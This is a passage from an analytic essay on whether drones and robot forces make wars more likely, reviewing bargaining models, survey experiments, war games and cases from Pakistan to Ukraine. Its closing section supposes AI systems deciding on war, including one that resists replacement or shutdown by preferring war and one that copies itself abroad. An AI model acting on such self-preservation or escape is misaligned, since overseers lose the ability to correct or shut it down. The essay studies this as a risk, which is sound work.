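Robots protect the soldiers they replace. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) reports that ground robots that search cars and prod suspected roadside bombs have saved many soldiers' lives. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) reports that the United States made 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot.

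People under American drones had little means of striking back at American cities. Sterbenz and Trager distinguish the cost of sending force abroad from the cost of war, which depends mostly on the harm the enemy can do. Robots lower the cost of sending force, but against an enemy with long-range missiles, the cost of war stays high, and so does the leader's own risk. Robots therefore make war less costly for a leader mainly when the opponent is weak.

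### Cheaper war and greater bias

Lives are only part of what a leader weighs. Suppose that state 1 loses 0.10 from war, as before, with 0.07 in lives and 0.03 in money, and that robots eliminate the loss of life without changing the financial loss. The effect on the leader depends on which of these losses he feels.

| | Leader who mainly feels money | Leader who mainly feels deaths |
|---|---|---|
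| Share of lives felt | 10% | 50% |
| Share of money felt | 50% | 10% |
| Cost felt with soldiers | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Cost felt with robots | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Cost share (λ) with soldiers | 22% | 38% |
| Cost share (λ) with robots | 50% | 10% |
| Reduction in the bargaining range | 0.007 | 0.035 |

Whether robot forces widen the gap between leaders and citizens depends on whether voters punished leaders for deaths. If a leader mainly feels the deaths, robots widen the gap, because he feels a smaller share of the losses that remain. If he mainly feels the financial losses, robots narrow it by removing deaths he used to ignore, so he feels a larger share of what his country loses. Either kind of leader loses less by going to war, so the bargaining range, meaning the settlements both sides prefer to war, shrinks.

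In democracies, deaths have probably restrained leaders more than financial costs have, since casualties in Vietnam troubled Americans much more than the war's rising cost did. Governments can also postpone a war's taxes by borrowing, but they cannot postpone its deaths. Money may be the greater restraint in Russia, where the government pays large bonuses to recruits and faces little open protest over the dead.

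The result also depends on the assumption that robots don't change the cost in money. If they raised it from 0.03 to 0.06, the leader who mainly feels money would feel a cost of 0.030 instead of 0.022, and the range would widen. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, thinks that drones save money too. She puts the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and the cost of keeping one American soldier in Afghanistan at $2.1 million a year. The comparison with the F-22 overstates the saving, because a Reaper can't do a fighter's job against an enemy with air defenses.

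A larger gap in the cost share does not always mean more wars that harm the leader's own country. Suppose no settlement is available and the leader mainly feels deaths. With soldiers, he would fight for any gain above 0.038, but the country benefits only if the gain exceeds 0.10. With robots, these thresholds fall to 0.003 and 0.03. He fights more often, but the range of gains for which he would fight at a loss to his country shrinks from 0.062 to 0.027. He could still start more wars that harm his country if small disputes are much more common than large ones.

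Robots can make a leader's political bias more dangerous without increasing it, because they can reduce the destruction of war without changing the leader's shares of the gains and losses. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, two equally matched countries with equally biased leaders can avoid war through a binding deal if the bias is no higher than 1.5. If robots on both sides cut the wealth that war destroys from 10% to 3%, the limit falls to 1.15, though two unbiased leaders would still never fight.

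### Why cheap wars may not stay cheap

Gartzke's theory of robot war rests on a distinction between two uses of violence, conquest and coercion. A mugger who knocks a man out and empties his pockets is conquering, while one who threatens him until he hands over his wallet is coercing. Conquest needs only strength, but coercion needs the victim's consent, so it depends on how much each side is willing to endure. Fighting also shows both sides who is stronger and who cares more, which eventually ends wars that began because they disagreed about this.

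Armies have long replaced soldiers with machines, but until recently somebody still had to be near the enemy to make decisions. Remote control and automation remove that need. Gartzke expects fighting to become more frequent as a result, because fewer casualties make societies less reluctant to fight. He also expects it to become less decisive, because a state that risks only machines shows how good its machines are but not how much it would sacrifice to win.

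He illustrates the difference with a 1967 *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight a war by computer simulation and then kill the citizens the computer lists as dead. Such a war would show which side could bear more losses, but not which had the stronger forces. A war between robots shows which side has the stronger forces, but it shows which can bear more losses only if the machines are expensive relative to what the two sides are fighting over.

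Gartzke thinks "costless" war will not stay costless. A war that hurt neither side could not settle a serious dispute, because the loser would have no reason to give in. One side would then look for a way to hurt the other, and with few soldiers on the battlefield, civilians would be the easiest people to reach.

He admits that nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants, so he reasons from theory and analogy. His claim about decisiveness seems more secure than his claim about attacks on civilians, because it follows directly from what a cheap weapon can reveal. Attacks on civilians depend on whether they work and whether the attackers are willing to make them.

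### When only one side has robots

Few states will have capable robot forces at first, so robots will mostly face human opponents. Gartzke expects opponents who care little about the issue to concede, since they cannot win a battle, and more determined ones to avoid battle and attack the stronger state's leaders, supply lines, allies and population. They have some reason to expect this to work, because a state that fights with machines has shown that it dislikes casualties. It may also have joined the war only because machines reduced the risk to its own soldiers.

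His example is Somalia, where the forces of the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid killed 18 Americans in 1993, after which President Clinton decided to withdraw. But those Americans were soldiers on a distant mission, and the United States responded to the killing of civilians on September 11 by going to war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects robots to shift casualties to tourists, embassy staff, exchange students and journalists, and predicts that these deaths would give a president a reason to continue fighting. If so, retaliation would not replace the restraint lost when fewer soldiers die, because the deaths of citizens would strengthen the leader whose war provoked them.

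Sterbenz and Trager disagree with part of this account. They argue that a strong state can credibly threaten to use robots because it would lose so little by doing so. The two positions are compatible, since an opponent can be sure that a state will send drones and still doubt that it would accept serious losses.

Low-risk threats may also cause wars. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to pursue minor issues that were previously not worth fighting over, and to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. A strong state has little to lose in a confrontation with a weak one, so it cannot show that it is serious by taking risks. Defending a reputation gives both sides a reason to refuse compromises that they would otherwise accept.

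The earlier model, in which state 1 makes a single demand without knowing state 2's cost of war, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With the same numbers as before, robots raise the chance of war from about 44.5% to 46% if leader 1 mainly feels the financial cost of war. If he mainly feels the deaths, they raise it from 40.5% to 49%.

### When both sides have robots

A battle between robot armies settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result. Gartzke doubts that a loser would accept defeat over anything important, because its people would be unharmed, it could build more robots, and it would know that the winner is reluctant to lose people. Air attacks in 1991 wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. To make a robot victory last, the winner has to destroy the factories that would build replacements or start killing people.

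Something similar happened in the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in heavy bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. But the bombers could rarely hit military targets, so both countries turned to bombing cities. Gartzke also considers the possibility that robot armies could become too valuable to risk, like the British and German battle fleets that spent most of the First World War in port. That would protect civilians and either bring human soldiers back to the battlefield or deter war.

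In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), the philosopher Vincent Müller accepts that robots make war more likely by lowering the risk to the side that has them, but says this is true of every weapon that strikes from a distance, including David's sling. He argues that the risk of war falls again once the other side has the weapon too.

Müller's optimism about robot armies does not follow from the argument he gives. A second state's robot army puts the first state's people back in danger only if it can reach them. If the two armies destroy only each other, neither side's people are in danger. In the bargaining model, if leaders on both sides feel equally reduced costs, the chance of war stays the same when the uncertainty is about those costs but rises when it is about military strength. Müller's optimism is therefore best justified if robots can threaten cities, as Gartzke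 fears they will.

Sterbenz and Trager expect little change between equally strong states, because each can still devastate the other. Such states would still show their resolve by taking risks, such as stationing troops where an attack would kill them. The main new danger is speed. Autonomous weapons may give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and two such systems may react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, as trading programs did in the May 2010 American stock market crash. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more worried about small clashes, which robots make easier to start and could grow into larger wars.

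### Leaders who no longer need soldiers

Robots could also make leaders less dependent on their citizens. Gartzke suggests that popular government arose partly because rulers needed ordinary people as workers and found it cheaper to win their consent than to coerce them. Machines that can patrol a foreign city at low cost could also patrol the ruler's own capital. They would make occupation attractive again and give rulers less reason to keep their citizens loyal.

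He calls this idea highly speculative, but it is the clearest way robots could increase political bias as well as reduce what a country loses by fighting. A ruler who did not need loyal citizens could ignore higher taxes and lost provinces as easily as deaths, while keeping his full share of any gains. This would increase his bias and the number of disputes that no deal could settle.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a battlefield with few people on it has few witnesses. Journalists and legislators would find it harder to learn what the machines had done, and even in a stable democracy, citizens cannot punish a leader for a war they hardly know about. The researchers' main proposal is that states should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them, partly because soldiers on the ground keep war costly for the state that starts it.

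That proposal deliberately keeps people in danger to restrain their leaders. Its value depends on how many wars it prevents, and it does nothing for a soldier killed in a war that happens anyway.

### Whose costs count

The comparison so far has been between a leader and his own citizens, and adding state 2's losses changes the result. If each side loses 0.10 in a war, and robots cut state 1's loss to 0.03, the combined loss falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Total harm from war would then rise only if wars became more than 54% more frequent. If robots cut both sides' losses to 0.03, wars would have to become more than three times as frequent.

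Müller weighs how much less terrible robots would make wars against how much more often wars would happen. He expects the balance to be favorable because robots do not rape, panic or take revenge unless someone programs them to, they can wait for the enemy to fire first, and they record what they do, which makes it easier to prosecute crimes. But he estimates neither quantity, and he thinks the result would be bad if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain.

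The total does not show who benefits. In the one-sided case, the whole benefit goes to state 1's soldiers, and state 2's soldiers and civilians lose from every additional war unless robots also kill fewer of them per war. The philosopher Michael Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, doubts that leaders will use precision only to spare people. He argues that because drones are easy to use, leaders are tempted to relax the rules about whom they may kill, and that American presidents have done so without public debate.

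The effect of robot forces on later generations is less clear. Müller expects less harm to them because fewer people would be killed, injured or traumatized. But with robots, a state loses money instead of lives, and it can borrow money. People who cannot yet vote may then have to repay the debt from more wars, and if Gartzke is right that robot wars end less conclusively, they may also inherit the disputes.

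### Deterrence and rescue

Defenders of force that puts fewer lives at risk deny that using it more readily is always bad. In *"Efficiency" in the Law and Ethics of Targeted Killing?* (2011), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, the law professor Kenneth Anderson set out the argument he opposes. According to that argument, as drones get better at sparing civilians and their own side's forces, states become less inhibited about resorting to force, so better conduct in war leads to too much war. In *Efficiency in Bello and Ad Bellum* (2012), he replied that "easier" does not mean "too easy". Calling force too easy requires some idea of the right amount of force, and he thinks economic reasoning about total welfare cannot supply one for war.

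He is right that the common argument needs a standard, but the bargaining models provide a modest one. A war is a waste if both countries would have preferred an available settlement, and a leader who suffers little from war is more likely to fight such a war. This standard does not require calculating the right number of wars, though it does not cover wars that protect people whom neither government represents.

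Robot forces might also prevent aggression. Deterrence theorists have usually held that a threat is believable if the state making it commits something valuable, as when the United States stationed thousands of troops in Germany during the Cold War. Zegart argues that such a threat shows willingness to start a fight but not to continue it, because voters tire of casualties. A state with drones can say, "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me", and an opponent cannot hope to outlast it.

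The bargaining model supports her only if the robots belong to the state that would otherwise have to give in to demands. Suppose leader 1, who makes the demands, feels 2.2% of his own war costs. If robots halve the cost that leader 2 could feel from resisting, the chance of war falls from 44.5% to 39%, because leader 1 expects more resistance and demands less. In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn gives a reason to expect robots to favor the state facing demands. Defensive robots need less mobility and fight on familiar ground, so a defender may be able to afford more of them than an attacker. But he also thinks that taking people off the battlefield may make wars easier to start.

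Forcing an opponent to change course is harder than deterring an attack, though, because the threat must come with a promise of safety for those who comply. Armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorist groups, according to an article by Kelly Grieco and Wesley Hutto that the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarizes. Constant surveillance and easy strikes make resisting more dangerous, but they also make it hard to assure the targets that the strikes will stop.

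The most sympathetic case for force that puts few soldiers at risk is rescue. When the United States sent armed drones to Libya in 2011, Anderson observed in *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare* that some people who might otherwise have opposed drones found them irresistible for a humanitarian war. A leader who sends troops to stop a massacre abroad asks them to risk their lives for people who cannot vote for him. In 1994, weeks after its troops left Somalia, the United States declined to intervene in Rwanda while militias and soldiers killed more than half a million people. If fear of casualties prevented that rescue, robots might have made it possible.

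Robots could help in a rescue only if they could protect people from the kind of killing taking place. In Rwanda, neighbors with machetes did much of the killing, at roadblocks and in churches. Drones that can hit a vehicle cannot easily guard a village. Ground robots might be able to, but a government could also use them to occupy the country for a worse purpose.

David Cortright, in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), accepts that drones can spare civilians but considers it more important whether a state should use force at all. Robots affect that decision most when the attacking state has little at stake, because the prospect of its own casualties would otherwise have kept it out. States usually have little at stake in rescues and in attacks on weak countries over minor grievances. Robots make both easier, and the leader's reasons for fighting determine which one the state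 carries out.

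## Evidence from drones and robots on decisions to use force

Most of the evidence on whether low-risk weapons make people more willing to fight concerns drones, because governments have used them long enough for researchers to study the effects. Much of it comes from survey experiments, which describe the same mission to different groups and change only the weapon, and from war games, in which officers and officials act out a crisis. Both methods record what people say they would do. Records of real strikes show what governments did, but researchers can't tell from them what those governments would have done without drones.

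### How much drones raise public support

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested how Americans react to an attack that puts no American in danger. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults a mock news story about a U.S. plan to attack al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Some people read that the attack would use drones, some that it would use bombs from crewed aircraft that the militants probably could not shoot down, and some that it would use paratroopers. Each person then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke repeated the experiment with 1,202 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

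Support was high whatever the weapon. In the representative sample, after adjustment for age, party and other traits, the odds of choosing the highest level of support were 28% lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If 40% of the drone group had chosen that answer, about 32% of the paratrooper group would have. On Mechanical Turk, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Without the adjustments, the odds in the representative sample were 21% lower, a difference hard to distinguish from chance.

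Support for crewed aircraft was not clearly different from support for drones. Walsh and Schulzke think Americans already see air war as nearly safe for pilots, because enemies have shot down few American pilots in recent conflicts. If so, replacing soldiers with aircraft did more to reduce public reluctance than replacing pilots with drones. Drones might matter more against an enemy that can shoot down aircraft, but current drones are easier to shoot down than most crewed planes.

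Respondents expected many more American casualties from an attack by paratroopers, but they thought all three attacks about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. The safety of American personnel therefore seems to explain the preference for drones. Respondents in the drone group read that no personnel would be at risk, which may have drawn their attention to safety. But Walsh and Schulzke left out this information in another experiment and found a similar pattern.

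Voters might turn against drone strikes that kill many bystanders, even if the strikes keep their own troops safe. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes an earlier experiment whose versions included a raid with about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. Support seemed to depend more on civilian deaths than on American ones.

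Walsh and Schulzke also varied the purpose of the mission. People preferred drones to riskier kinds of attack whether the aim was to fight terrorists, stop an aggressor, change another country's government or protect civilians. The preference tended to be weakest for fighting terrorists, probably because Americans already accept casualties to counter a direct threat. If this is right, drones add most to public support when the country has less at stake, as in rescues and minor grievances. These are also the cases where robots should affect leaders' decisions most.

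### Whether drones make people ignore alternatives

Walsh and Schulzke then tested for moral hazard directly. They told about 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk that American forces planned to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Depending on the respondent, the plan used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that the secretary of defense found the decision easy because alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were unlikely to work. The other half read that the decision was difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. They reasoned that if drones create moral hazard, people who read about drones would not care whether a good alternative existed.

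A good alternative to force lowered the odds of stronger support by about 49% for drones, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the moral hazard argument's predictions failed.

That conclusion seems too strong. In the bargaining model, even a leader who feels none of the costs of war accepts a good enough settlement. The moral hazard argument therefore implies that more people will support an avoidable attack if it uses drones, not that they will ignore the alternatives. Comparing answers within each type of attack does not test this prediction. With about 190 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference between weapons.

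Later work also casts doubt on the main result. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones for missions that would be especially dangerous for soldiers. Respondents who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a more dangerous mission than those who read about ground troops. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh let respondents believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

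These results suggest that drones have at most a modest direct effect on American opinion. They do not rule out a political effect, because respondents in all the experiments were considering attacks that had not yet happened. A president who sends soldiers also has to consider how voters will react if some of those soldiers die.

### Whether officers send drones more readily

Voters do not launch strikes, so it matters more whether officers and leaders prefer drones. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) surveyed 78 officers who were students or staff at two US Air Force colleges. They read that a state was developing chemical weapons and had threatened its neighbors with them, and that the United States planned to destroy the production plant with special forces, crewed bombers or drones. They then said whether they would launch the mission. Lin-Greenberg put the same question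 to 303 members of the public.

Both officers and civilians were more willing to approve missions that used drones, partly because drones reduced the risk to American forces. However, there were only about 26 officers for each weapon, so the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 40 percentage points or more. In a second experiment with the public, people preferred a crewed or ground mission that was likely to succeed over a drone mission that was less likely to.

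Drones may also lead governments to take smaller risks they used to avoid. Lin-Greenberg's example is Iran, which rarely entered Pakistan's airspace when it had only crewed aircraft to send. After building up its drone fleet in the 2010s, it sent several drones across the border in 2017, and Pakistan shot one of them down. This fits the idea that governments launch more missions when no crew is at risk, but Iran's reasons for spying on Pakistan could have changed over the same period.

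American drone strikes in Pakistan show how much policy matters too. One count in Walsh and Schulzke's book lists two strikes in 2006 and four in 2007, when the United States attacked only after finding a particular militant leader. In 2008 it began to allow strikes on unidentified groups of armed men who behaved like militants, and the number of strikes rose to 34 that year, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010. It then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, when Washington introduced stricter rules to protect civilians.

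The United States had armed drones throughout this period, so changes in the technology alone cannot explain the sixtyfold rise between 2006 and 2010 and the later fall. Drones probably still made the peak possible, since it is hard to imagine any president ordering 119 commando raids in one year in a country with which the United States was not officially at war. But nobody can say how many of those attacks would have happened without drones, and some might have been less precise bombings.

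### What happens when a drone is lost

Using drones or robots also changes what happens after the other side fights back. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before he was rescued. His story became major news, while a Predator drone shot down over Bosnia that August attracted much less attention.

Whether an aircraft has a crew can also affect how a government responds to losing it. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of the crew died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, imposed sanctions on Turkey and moved air defenses into the region.

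In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gives two reasons to expect states to retaliate less for a lost drone. Leaders have less need to deter further attacks when the loss is small, and a lost machine causes less anger than a dead or captured pilot. Angry people take more risks and care less about the consequences of revenge. A government can also hide the loss of a drone more easily, since there is no prisoner for the enemy to show on television.

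The prospect of losing their own soldiers restrains leaders from using force, but Lin-Greenberg's argument implies that once soldiers have died, their deaths can push leaders to fight harder. Replacing soldiers with drones or robots could therefore make a first use of force more likely and later escalation less likely.

Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which teams of national security professionals had to respond to the loss of an American aircraft. The teams faced the same crisis, except that some had lost a crewed aircraft and others a drone. Observers recorded the discussions as well as the decisions, so he could see whether people mentioned revenge, reputation or the enemy's capabilities. Teams that lost a drone showed more restraint, and survey experiments with military officers supported the result.

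*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) extends the argument to American spy flights in the Cold War and Israel's operations against its neighbors. According to Alnajar's review, the book's war games involved 28 mid-career professionals. That is too few for precise estimates, especially since people who decide in teams produce only a handful of separate decisions. The book also uses seven survey experiments, one with 1,609 people.

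Some of the historical cases support his theory better than others. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board. In February 2018, by contrast, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16. Alnajar notes that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defenses in response, even though the pilot survived. But that clash had begun when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, so using a drone did not prevent a dangerous escalation.

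Drones are also more likely than crewed aircraft to be attacked. In one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening Su-25 jet with a pilot inside. This weakens the case that drones make crises safer. For example, if a crewed plane that enters a rival's airspace has a 10% chance of being shot down, and half of such losses lead to retaliation, the chance of retaliation is 5% per flight. A drone with a 50% chance of being shot down is safer only if fewer than 10% of drone losses lead to retaliation. If the state also flies twice as many missions because it has drones, that threshold falls to 5%.

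Lin-Greenberg expects more confrontations but milder ones. MIT News quotes him as saying that leaders are using force in a wider range of situations, but that this does not necessarily lead to escalation. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg's book never combines the two effects to estimate whether overall violence will increase. Lin-Greenberg also concedes that drones shrink the bargaining range, and a few pages later he suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports without mentioning this. Alnajar's objection seems right, because each incident might be less dangerous while the relationship between two rivals became more dangerous, and experiments on single incidents cannot detect this.

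### Three ways robots could lead to war

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in August 2023, examines the same question for AI-controlled weapons. It models a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would increase the incentive to attack only marginally.

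In the bargaining model, lower costs narrow the bargaining range and a private political benefit can close it. Better odds of winning only shift the range, so they should not cause war if both sides know about them.

But the two sides may not know how good a new weapon is until someone uses it. In the earlier example where state 1 was unsure of the two armies' strength, its chance of winning could fall anywhere in a band 0.30 wide, and the risk of war was 33% when both leaders felt the full costs. If untested robots widened that band to 0.40, the risk would rise to 50%. Robots that improve a state's odds of winning could therefore lead to war through Fearon's information problem, even if they did not reduce the costs of war.

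The dissertation also finds that some kinds of robots can help deter an attack. It recommends that the United States develop weapons that improve its chances of winning and make mobilization cheaper, rather than weapons that lower the economic cost of fighting. Cheaper mobilization makes a promise to defend another country more believable, because keeping the promise costs less. Lower fighting costs also help the defender, but they help an attacker too once it copies the technology. Following the advice requires separating the two kinds of savings, which may be difficult, since a robot that is cheap to deploy is probably also cheap to lose.

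The RAND dissertation also tested whether robots changed Russians' support for a military intervention. The robots had no significant effect, while moral arguments influenced support the most. This agrees with McDonald and Walsh's result in the United States. However, the survey may have missed a small effect, and some Russians may have hidden their real views.

### Air wars over Libya and Iran

Recent wars offer some evidence about what governments do when few of their own people are in danger. The American campaign in Libya in 2011 included 145 drone strikes, by the Pentagon's count. When the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution expired, the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply because the operation did not amount to "hostilities". One of its reasons was that American forces faced little risk of casualties. The House of Representatives voted against authorizing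 the campaign but also refused to cut off funding, and the operation continued.

This is the clearest example of low risk weakening a legal check on the use of force. But crewed aircraft also took part, so the government's argument depended on the safety of the whole campaign, and it could have made the same argument without drones. That fits Walsh and Schulzke's finding that the public sees little difference between drones and crewed aircraft.

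The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, was also fought mainly from the air, with crewed aircraft and missiles. Iran struck back at American forces across the region, and on the second day one of its drones killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. In early polls, more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them, but within about a week both the Senate and the House had voted down resolutions to end American involvement.

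The war therefore went ahead without majority support. This fits the weak version of Caverley's theory, in which insulated voters merely let leaders do as they like. The deaths in Kuwait fit Gartzke's expectation that an opponent who cannot win in the air will attack elsewhere. But the war is poor evidence about robot forces, because most of the attackers' missions had crews, and presidents ordered large air campaigns long before they had armed drones.

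### Robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of what happens when both sides have many drones. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned war, cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. President Zelensky set a goal of producing a million in 2024. Russia made deals with Iran to build thousands of unmanned weapons at home.

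Drones have not taken people off the battlefield in Ukraine, where Russia alone has lost several hundred thousand soldiers since 2022. Small drones replace some scouts and gunners, but they also find and kill soldiers who would once have been out of reach. Both armies still need infantry to hold ground, and infantry are easy targets for cheap drones. Machines keep a country's own soldiers safe when the enemy has none, as in Yemen or Pakistan, but may not when the enemy has as many.

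The war in Ukraine cannot show whether robots make leaders more willing to start wars. Russia invaded with about 150,000 soldiers and expected to win quickly, and both sides built most of their drones after the war began. The invasion is, however, an example of how a government can underestimate a war's losses. Leaders who expect robots to keep their losses low may make the same mistake if the enemy also has robots, and start a war that neither they nor their country would have chosen had they known the losses.

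Drones have not kept the war in Ukraine away from civilians either. In January 2024, Russian rockets and drones killed dozens of people in Ukrainian cities and damaged a maternity hospital and several schools. Gartzke expected robots to lead to attacks on civilians because there would be few soldiers left to kill. In Ukraine, soldiers and civilians are both being killed, which suggests that a state may attack civilians for other reasons, such as to wear down the other side's will to fight.

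### The claim that studies show more wars

The evidence does not show that countries start more conflicts when they have autonomous weapons, though opponents of these weapons sometimes say that studies show this. Many of the works behind the claim are arguments about what is likely to happen. Gartzke reasons from theory and analogy, as do Simmons-Edler and his colleagues. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, writes that armed drones "may lower political thresholds" for using force by making it seem less risky. *Ghost in the Machine* argues from history that machines will probably make wars easier to start and harder to finish.

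Walsh and Schulzke measured Americans' support for hypothetical attacks, and Lin-Greenberg measured officers' and civilians' willingness to launch them. All of these attacks used remotely piloted aircraft, in which a person decides when to fire. The RAND dissertation covers autonomous weapons, but its finding about the likelihood of war comes from a model. None of these studies counts the conflicts that countries start when they have such weapons and when they don't.

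Officers and voters in these American experiments are somewhat readier to approve a mission if it puts fewer of their own people at risk, though the effect on voters disappeared when weather was the stated reason for the choice of weapon. Governments with drones have carried out strikes and spy flights that they would probably not have attempted with crews. Most were limited operations against weak opponents or brief intrusions by rivals, which are very different from a decision to start a war.

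A better test would compare countries' disputes before and after they acquired armed drones, as Margulies did for conscription. More than 80 countries now operate drones of some kind, so there would be enough cases. But governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy drones, and they tend to use them for missions they already want to carry out. Disputes could therefore rise after a purchase because the government already expected to fight. A fair comparison would need countries that acquired drones for an unrelated reason, such as an ally's decision to sell them.

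## AI systems as decision-makers in conflict

In every example so far, a person decides whether to fight, even when machines do most of the fighting. An AI system might one day make that decision or give the decisive advice. It would have no children who could be drafted and could not be voted out of office, but it may not follow that it would have no stake in war and would therefore be biased toward it.

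### What an AI system can lose

The premise that an AI system has little to lose is mostly right. A war can destroy the computers an AI system runs on, but the system cannot lose family, go bankrupt or go to prison. Whether some future system could suffer is an open question.

The argument also assumes that a decision-maker ignores losses it does not suffer. People tend to do this, as the votes of legislators without draft-age sons suggest. But a chess program loses nothing when its queen is captured, and it still gives up the queen only for something worth more, because its designers or its training gave the queen a value. An AI system that decided on war would likewise act on whatever value its training and instructions gave to a soldier's life or a lost province, whether or not it felt anything.

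For an AI system, political bias is the weight it gives to its country's gains from war divided by the weight it gives to its country's losses. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, war brings each country expected plunder of 20 and expected losses of 30. A system that gave losses no weight would be biased toward war only if it gave some weight to gains. Kant's king both escapes the losses and collects the conquered land.

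| Weight on gains | Weight on losses | Political bias (B) | Value of war to the system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −10 | Peace |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.1 | Peace |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 30 | War |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 20 | War |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No preference |

An AI system that gives a hundred times less weight to every cost and benefit makes the same choices as before. A system with no stake in the outcome has no preference between war and peace, so its decision would depend on its instructions, the wording of the question or chance. That is a good reason not to put it in charge, but lacking a stake does not bias it toward war.

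An AI system with no stake in a war also lacks some human reasons for fighting. It has no career, so it would not start a war to win an election or prolong one for fear of prison after a defeat. But citizens would also lose their main means of control, the threat to vote a leader out. They could threaten to switch the system off, but this would affect its choices only if it gave weight to staying in operation. A system that did might, like a leader afraid of losing office, prefer war to a peace that led to its replacement.

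### A system that copies its principal

Suppose a president's staff train a system to decide as he would. If it copies his interests accurately, it copies his bias too. If his bias is 3, the system would attack an equally rich neighbor at even odds of winning, as he would.

An AI system that shares the leader's bias would change nothing if leaders decided alone, but most need other people to cooperate. Suppose the leader cannot attack without a general who has a bias of 1 and may refuse. The general agrees only if the chance of winning is above 62.5%, so they start no war at even odds. If the leader replaces the general with a system that shares his own bias, he attacks at even odds.

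An AI system that misunderstands a leader's interests could be less biased toward war than he is. It might learn those interests from his speeches, in which he talks about the citizens' welfare more often than his next election, and take them at face value. A leader who noticed this would probably have the system corrected.

### A system that serves the population

A system that gives equal weight to every citizen's gains and losses has a bias of 1. Two such systems could always avoid war with a binding treaty. Without transfers, however, either would attack an equally rich neighbor if its chance of winning were high enough, because it counts only its own citizens' losses.

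A system that counted both populations equally would never attack for plunder, since one side's gain would cancel the other's loss and only the destruction would remain. But it would also hand over any amount of wealth to avoid a war, and a rival that knew this could demand all of it.

Serving the population is also hard to define. A system that tried to please the typical voter would adopt that voter's interests, and Caverley's median voter, who pays less than the average tax, can have a bias of 1.8. A system that measured a death by lost earnings would count the death of a soldier from a poor town for less than that of a soldier from a rich town, and so would treat the casualty gap as a saving.

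### A system with goals of its own

An AI system that pursued its own goals might need electricity, computer chips and land but have little use for people. It could then give no weight to human deaths and little to lost hardware, which factories can replace. Suppose that 7 of the 10 that war destroys in each country is lives and 3 is property, and that the system counts none of the lives and a third of the property. It then counts 1 of the 10, a cost share of 0.1.

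This alone does not make war unavoidable. Two such systems would still have a range of 2 in which both would accept a deal, compared with 20 for two unbiased leaders. Each would attack if its chance of winning were above 51%, but losing a province would still matter to it because the province contains power stations.

The danger is greater if the system would lose little in a defeat. Suppose it could copy itself to computers abroad, so that it counted only a fifth of its country's losses but would control everything the country won. Its bias would be 5, too high for an unbiased opponent to buy off. But a system that depended on a few chip factories might have more to lose from war than any human leader, since a few missiles could destroy the factories.

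Peace between such systems might not help their citizens either. If the systems controlled their countries' treasuries, they could use treaties to loot each other's countries, as Jackson and Morelli's biased leaders might, without having to explain it to a legislature.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a world in which robots produce and consume almost everything. People starve as solar panels replace farmland, and pollution that poisons people does not matter to the machines. The story illustrates what could happen if AI systems gave no weight to human deaths, but it is not evidence that any system does so.

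### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can look up a language model's political bias, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what they did.

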